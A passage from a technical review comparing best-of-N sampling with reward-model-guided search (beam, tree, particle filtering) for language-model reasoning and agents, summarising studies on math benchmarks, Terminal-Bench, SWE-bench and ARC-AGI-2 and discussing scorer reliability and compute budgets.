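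Two papers from 2026 account for computation more strictly. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* sets its budget in queries to the language model, so a step uses more of the budget when another query has to judge it. *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* compares its search with plain sampling and with pruning on the same hardware, with a budget of 256 complete reasoning traces per problem, and measures tokens and delay as well as accuracy. Its search is built for reasoning models and has a warm-up threshold of 12,000 tokens. The solutions in Cinquin and colleagues' tests had only about ten steps, so results from such tests may not carry over to models that reason at this length.

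Best-of-N and guided search also need to use the same rule for picking the final answer. Liu and colleagues varied only this rule on MATH-500, with the reward model Skywork-PRM-7B. Accuracy was 83.0% when the system chose the solution whose lowest-scoring step scored highest, and 87.0% when it added up the final scores of all solutions that gave the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total. A study that used different rules for best-of-N and beam search could therefore find a four-point difference even if guidance had no effect.

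### Problem difficulty and budget

Snell and colleagues ran the first broad comparison, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 problems from MATH. They first tried a process reward model trained on the human step labels of Lightman and colleagues, but its errors were easy to exploit, even with best-of-N. They suspected that labels for GPT-4's solutions did not suit PaLM 2's. So they trained a new scorer on continuations sampled from their own model, and its scores estimate how likely that model is to reach a correct answer from a given step.

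The researchers compared best-of-N, beam search and lookahead search, with up to 256 sampled answers. In lookahead search, the model writes up to k further steps from each candidate before the scorer rates it. This should make the scores more accurate, but it uses up the budget faster. With k = 3, each candidate counts as four samples, so a budget of 256 samples allows only 64 candidates. All three methods chose the final answer by score-weighted voting.

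Beam search did much better than best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse. Lookahead search generally did worst at the same budget. Some high-scoring solutions from search showed signs of over-optimisation, either ending in repetitive steps with little content or being only one or two steps long.

The results depended strongly on difficulty. Snell and colleagues estimated the model's success rate on each problem from 2,048 samples and divided the problems into five equal groups:

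| Difficulty for the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Two easiest groups | Beam search got worse as the budget grew, and best-of-N did not |
| Next two groups | Beam search consistently beat best-of-N |
| Hardest group | No method made much progress |

On easy problems, several of the N samples are probably already correct, so step-by-step selection can add little, and each extra selection risks a harmful scoring error. On harder problems, correct solutions are rare among complete samples, so step-by-step selection becomes useful because it can reach rarer outputs. On the hardest problems, the model may rarely write even correct individual steps to select from.

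Choosing the better method for each difficulty group nearly matched or beat best-of-N with as few as a quarter of the samples, for example 16 instead of 64. These counts exclude the samples used to estimate a problem's difficulty. Snell and colleagues also tested a version that estimates difficulty without knowing the answers, by averaging the scorer's ratings of the same 2,048 samples. Counting those samples would raise the total from 16 to 2,064. The saving therefore shows what could be possible if difficulty could be predicted with little computation.

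The same study compared independent samples with revisions. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned a model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one. They chose wrong answers that resembled the correct one so that the model would learn to edit instead of starting again. The trained model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, because its training data had no examples of leaving a correct answer unchanged. The system therefore selected from all the answers in a chain of revisions instead of returning the last.

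With this selection, a chain of N revisions did slightly better than N independent samples from the same model. At a budget of 128 answers, one long chain worked best on easy problems, and several shorter chains worked best on hard ones. Adapting the number and length of chains to the difficulty of the problem beat best-of-N with as few as a quarter of the samples, such as 64 instead of 256, again not counting the compute needed to estimate difficulty. The number of answers also doesn't reflect waiting time, which is much longer for a chain.

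### The scorer and the size of the model

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with many more models, using language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and seven process reward models. They tested budgets of 4 to 256 on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Besides best-of-N and beam search, they included DVTS, which splits the budget into separate searches.

Which method did better depended on the reward model. Guided search generally beat best-of-N with the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math reward models, but best-of-N won most of the time with Math-Shepherd and two RLHFlow models. For Llama-3.1-8B, guided search with these reward models did worse than a majority vote, which needs no reward model. The reward models had been trained on solutions by other language models, and Liu and colleagues argue that unfamiliar solutions led to scoring errors. Those errors affect beam search at every step but best-of-N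 only at the end.

With the same language model and nominal budget, guided search generated nearly twice as many tokens with one RLHFlow reward model as with the other. The solutions in that reward model's training data averaged 333 tokens, compared with 237 for the other, so it may have learned to score longer solutions higher. Because guided search can steer the model towards longer or shorter text, two runs with the same number of candidates can generate different amounts of text.

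The best method also depended on the model and on the difficulty of the problem:

| Size of the language model | Easy problems | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 billion parameters | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7 to 32 billion | DVTS | DVTS | Beam search |
| 72 billion | Best-of-N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

Here a problem is easy if the model solves it in at least half of its samples and hard if the model solves it in fewer than 10%. Liu and colleagues used fixed limits because dividing problems into equal groups does not work for strong models. Qwen2.5-72B solved 76% of the MATH-500 problems more than 80% of the time, so most of the "difficult" groups would have contained easy problems.

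They say size matters because larger models reason well enough not to need help at each step. The bottom row is less certain than the others, because few MATH-500 problems are hard for a 72-billion-parameter model. A scorer may also be less useful to a model whose errors are few and too subtle for the scorer to detect.

The paper's title compares extra sampling with a larger model, not guidance with filtering. With 512 samples per problem, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 72.2% on MATH-500, while a Llama model with 405 billion scored 71.4% with a single answer per problem. On AIME 2024, the small model scored 10.0% and the large one 23.3%.

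### Plenty of computation or little time

Chen and colleagues' results were more favourable to tree search. On mathematics problems with equal generation budgets, Monte Carlo tree search did best, followed by beam search, best-of-N and majority voting. When they limited running time instead, best-of-N led at first, but tree search overtook it as the time limit increased. The paper shows these results as curves and doesn't state the margins.

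This ranking seems to contradict Snell and colleagues, who treated lookahead search as representative of tree search in practice and found it the weakest method. Liu and colleagues left tree search out for the same reason. But Monte Carlo tree search can return to earlier steps and averages several results, so a single misleading score affects it less. Chen and colleagues' scorer may also have been more reliable, because they kept only training labels on which several language models agreed about where the error was.

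Best-of-N leads early because, unlike tree search, it does not have to wait for scores between rounds. The running time at which tree search overtakes it therefore depends on the hardware and software, and faster scoring would let tree search overtake it sooner.

Chen and colleagues also used their reward models to choose among finished programs. When a 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight programs per problem, choosing with a reward model trained on mathematics raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 14.2% to 22.6%. A reward model trained on code raised it to 18.7%, but did slightly better than the mathematics one on another benchmark, MBPP+. These results show that a reward model trained on mathematics can help filter finished programs, but the experiment did not test whether it can guide a model that is still writing code.

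### Twenty-three mathematics test sets

Cinquin and colleagues tested one language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with the process reward model from the same family. Their 23 test sets ranged from primary-school word problems to competition problems. Each set counts equally in the averages below.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated, relative to best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of eight samples correct (pass@8) | 79.8% | 1 |
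| Best-of-8 by final score | 72.7% | 1 |
| Beam search, four prefixes with six continuations each | 71.9% | 2.6 |
| Best of six candidates at each step | 71.6% | 0.7 |
| Majority vote among eight | 71.4% | 1 |
| Best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2% | 2.3 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 10.9 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 8.0 |

Best-of-8 had the highest average of any method that has to choose an answer, but its leads over beam search and tree search were not statistically significant (p = 0.19 and p = 0.99). The larger budgets favored guided search, since beam search used enough tokens for about 20 complete samples and tree search enough for 87. It is an open question whether best-of-N's accuracy would have risen further or begun to fall with 20 or 87 samples.

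A low score on one set, MMLU-STEM, pulls down tree search's average. On this collection of multiple-choice science questions, tree search scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, tree search averages 73.0% and best-of-8 averages 72.6%. Across all 23 sets, tree search was ahead on ten, best-of-8 was ahead on eleven, and they tied on two. Tree search led by ten percentage points on both AIME competitions, but that is only three problems out of 30 each time. The results therefore support a tie in accuracy, with tree search using about eleven times as much computation for generation.

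Greedy best-first search always extends the highest-scoring unfinished prefix anywhere in the tree. If early prefixes score higher than later ones, the search keeps returning to the early ones. It reached a finished solution only 53% of the time, which accounts for much of its low accuracy.

The problem with the scores is clearer in greedy step selection, where searching harder for high-scoring steps did not produce better solutions. Increasing the number of candidates from six to 20 more than tripled the tokens but lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 71.2%. Cinquin and colleagues also tried an adaptive rule that draws more candidates for a step until the expected improvement in score no longer justifies drawing another. The better version of this rule reached 71.4% with 1.7 times the tokens of best-of-8.

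The researchers then measured how well the score of a partial solution predicted whether the final answer was correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. It was higher on GSM8K and MATH, which the scorer had been trained on, than on the other datasets. They conclude that the scorer assigns credit poorly to early steps and does not generalise well.

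Part of the decline would occur even with a perfect scorer, because the outcome is less certain early in a solution. Suppose half of all early prefixes have an 80% chance of success and the other half 60%. Exact scores would then have a correlation of only 0.22 with the outcome. If the chances later separate into 95% and 45%, the correlation rises to 0.55. The falling correlation therefore shows that early scores are a weaker guide, but not how much of the weakness comes from scoring errors. The failure of larger candidate sets is better evidence of those errors.

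Tree search avoided some of these errors because it used only the scores of completed solutions, rating each step by the average score of the solutions it led to. This may explain why it ranked best among the guided methods. Choosing by final score still missed some correct solutions. At least one of the eight samples was correct 79.8% of the time, but best-of-8 returned a correct one 72.7% of the time, so a perfect final choice would add about seven points without any guidance.

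How best-of-8 combined the step scores also mattered more than the choice between best-of-8 and beam search. Taking the last score gave 72.7%, and taking the lowest, the average or the product gave about 72%. Adding the scores, which favours solutions with many steps, gave 67.6%.

In Joo and Klabjan's 2026 experiments with maximin search, ordinary beam search scored about the same as best-of-N on MATH-500 with 64 candidates. With their penalty for similar prefixes, the search led by two to four points.

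Cinquin and colleagues used a single pair of models, but they expect the result to hold for other scorers with the same weaknesses. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) varies how the scorer is trained while keeping the language model and beam search fixed. With twelve continuations per prefix, a scorer trained with the paper's new method beat one trained on outcomes by 4.9% on both MATH500 and a set of Chinese exam questions. A scorer trained on automatically generated step labels did much worse than either.

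### Agents that use tools

Filtering complete runs of an agent that executes commands on a computer requires a separate copy of the environment for each run. This is easy on a benchmark but often impossible on a user's own machine. Tree search has a similar difficulty because returning to an earlier step means restoring the files and programs to their state at that step.

Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, avoid both problems by choosing each action before running it. At each turn, one model proposes N actions, a second model reads them all and picks one, and the system executes only that action. In their theory, the guided agent does at least as well as the original on average if the chosen actions have an average advantage of zero or more, measured in the situations the guided agent reaches. The selector can therefore make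 mistakes, as long as its good choices outweigh them.

They tested the method on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent performs through a command line, with four attempts per task. The results below combine two selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Model proposing actions | Actions per turn | Tasks passed | Wrong solution submitted | Ran out of context | Output tokens, relative to one run |
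|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 1 | 73.3% | 20.2% | 4.2% | 1 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 4 | 77.9% | 19.5% | 1.1% | 3.6–3.9 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8 | 76.7% | 20.9% | 0.1% | 5.6–6.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 1 | 47.5% | 44.9% | 5.3% | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 | 52.8% | 38.5% | 6.0% | 5.2–5.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 8 | 55.2% | 34.6% | 5.9% | 8.2–8.7 |

The two models improved for different reasons. K2-Horizon gained 4.6 points with four candidate actions per turn, and about two-thirds of that gain came from runs that no longer filled the model's context, the amount of text it can process at once. The number of wrong solutions it submitted hardly changed, whereas Qwen submitted fewer. Guided runs took 40–50% fewer turns with both models, because the selectors tended to choose actions that edited or tested something over actions that only inspected files, and they rarely chose to repeat a failed command.

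Bhandari and colleagues compared the method only with a single run, so the experiment does not show whether it beats filtering complete runs. With K2-Horizon, sampling four actions per turn used about as many output tokens as four complete runs, so the natural comparison would have been best-of-4 over complete runs with the same selector. The token count also excludes the text that the selector reads at every turn. In public evaluations with different agent software, both selectors score about 88–90% on this benchmark when they do the tasks themselves. Someone able to run them could therefore skip the weaker model, and part of the improvement may come from the selectors' knowledge of the tasks.

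Filtering complete runs has produced large gains in software engineering when the scorer is good. *SWE-World* (2026) drew eight runs per problem on SWE-bench Verified. Its scorer, which writes a predicted test report before scoring a run, raised the success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two other scorers reached only 59.4% and 59.6% with the same runs, and one of them brought little improvement beyond five runs. The 13.2-point gain is larger than any in the Terminal-Bench experiment, but the tasks, models and scorers differ.

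A complete run can also be hard to judge. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examines a judge's scores for 180 runs on 36 Terminal-Bench tasks, each with both successful and failed runs. The median gap between scores was 0.049, and on 14 of the 36 tasks the gap was below 0.02. When scores are this close, a small error can change which run the system returns.

For agents that research a question on the web, *Explore Before Committing* (2026) argues that comparing finished runs comes too late, since each run has already settled on one line of inquiry. Filtering also assumes that someone can verify the answers, which is not possible when the task is to predict a future event. But a judge that guides such an agent step by step can't verify the answer either, and it has less evidence.

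Systems can select both during generation and among complete outputs. According to *Mid-Harness* (2026), Zainullina and colleagues used a trained scorer to rank actions in software tasks and then selected among complete runs. Scoring takes compute, which limits how much of it a system can do. *LatentSift* (2026) contrasts SWE-Gym, where a verifier helps to select among runs, with SWE-Search, where a language model uses tokens to estimate the value of every node in the search.

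### What one high-compute system is documented to do

Readers cannot tell from the price and score of a commercial high-compute mode whether it filters finished outputs, guides unfinished ones or does both. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) published the full design and code of a system that mainly filters finished outputs. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed.

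The system generates up to 29 candidate solutions independently, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Eight candidates come from text descriptions of the puzzle, ten from images and eleven from programs that the models write. The system stops early if the first candidates agree. Three GPT-5.2 judges then each read every candidate's reasoning in a single prompt of 30,000 to 80,000 tokens and pick a first and second choice. A first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one. The two grids with the most points become the guesses.

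In the official test, the system solved 72.9% of the tasks at $38.99 per task. The best single model at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 54.2% at $15.72. The ordinary GPT-5.2 solved 52.9% at $1.90, so one could run it about twenty times for the price of the full system. Land noted that newer models had already narrowed the gap at a much lower cost.

Varying the form of the input serves the same purpose as varying the prompt in best-of-N, and several puzzles had a correct solution only among the image candidates. The right answer to such a puzzle is often in the minority, so voting fails. On the public test set, using the judges solved seven more of the 167 test grids than a majority vote over the same candidates, and the judges accounted for 13% of the system's total cost.

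The design differs from pure best-of-N because a judge may combine parts of several candidates into a new answer instead of only selecting one. In the public test, the models could also run their programs and correct them before submitting a candidate, which is feedback within a single attempt. The official test did not allow this, so the models wrote most programs without seeing them run. Land reports that repeatedly revising candidates made them more alike and lowered performance. This is consistent with the tendency of revision chains to keep their first approach, but it comes from one system on one kind of puzzle.

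### The results side by side

| Study | Task | Scorer | Budget rule | Better method | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | MATH, 500 problems | Trained on the model's own continuations | Equal sampled answers, up to 256 | Beam search on harder problems and at small budgets, best-of-N on easy ones and at large budgets | Up to four times fewer samples if difficulty is known |
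| Liu and colleagues | MATH-500, AIME 2024 | Seven process reward models | Equal nominal budgets, 4 to 256 | Search for small models with suitable scorers, best-of-N for the largest | Varies with model and scorer |
| Chen and colleagues | Mathematics | Trained on filtered step labels | Equal generation, then equal time | Tree search, but best-of-N when time is short | Shown as curves |
| Cinquin and colleagues | 23 mathematics sets | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Unequal, 0.7 to 11 times the tokens of best-of-8 | Best-of-8, without a significant lead over beam or tree search | 0.8 and 1.5 points |
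| Joo and Klabjan | MATH-500, 64 candidates | 1.5-billion-parameter reward model | Equal candidates | Maximin search | 2.0 to 4.4 points over best-of-N |
| Puri and colleagues | MATH500 | Process reward model | 64 generated solutions | Particle filtering | 2.8 to 15.8 points over best-of-64 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | A stronger language model | 3.6 to 8.7 times the tokens of one run | Choosing each action, compared only with a single run | 3.4 to 7.7 points |

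The choice of scorer explains more of the disagreement between experiments than any other factor. When Liu and colleagues changed only the reward model, keeping the language model, problems and nominal budget the same, the result reversed. Guided search relies on scores for unfinished solutions many times in each attempt, and Cinquin and colleagues found those scores less reliable than scores for finished solutions.

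The effects of difficulty and model size probably have a common cause, since both change how often a complete sample is correct. Guidance helps most when complete samples are rarely correct but correct steps are still fairly common. This also helps explain why particle filtering improved on best-of-64 much more with general Llama models than with specialised mathematics models. How a search uses its scores matters too. Particle filtering and maximin search, both designed to tolerate scoring errors, beat best-of-N where ordinary beam search often did not.

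*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, draws on such findings to recommend best-of-N for simple tasks with a large compute budget, beam search for hard questions with a small one, and tree search for complex reasoning if the reward model is at least 90% accurate. A fixed accuracy threshold is too simple, however, because errors at the same rate per step add up over a longer solution.

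Many of the differences are also small compared with the uncertainty. At 75% accuracy on 500 problems, the standard error is about 1.9 points, and on a 30-problem AIME set it is several times larger. Comparing two methods on the same problems reduces the error, but a lead of a point or two on one test set is still weak evidence that the leading method is better.
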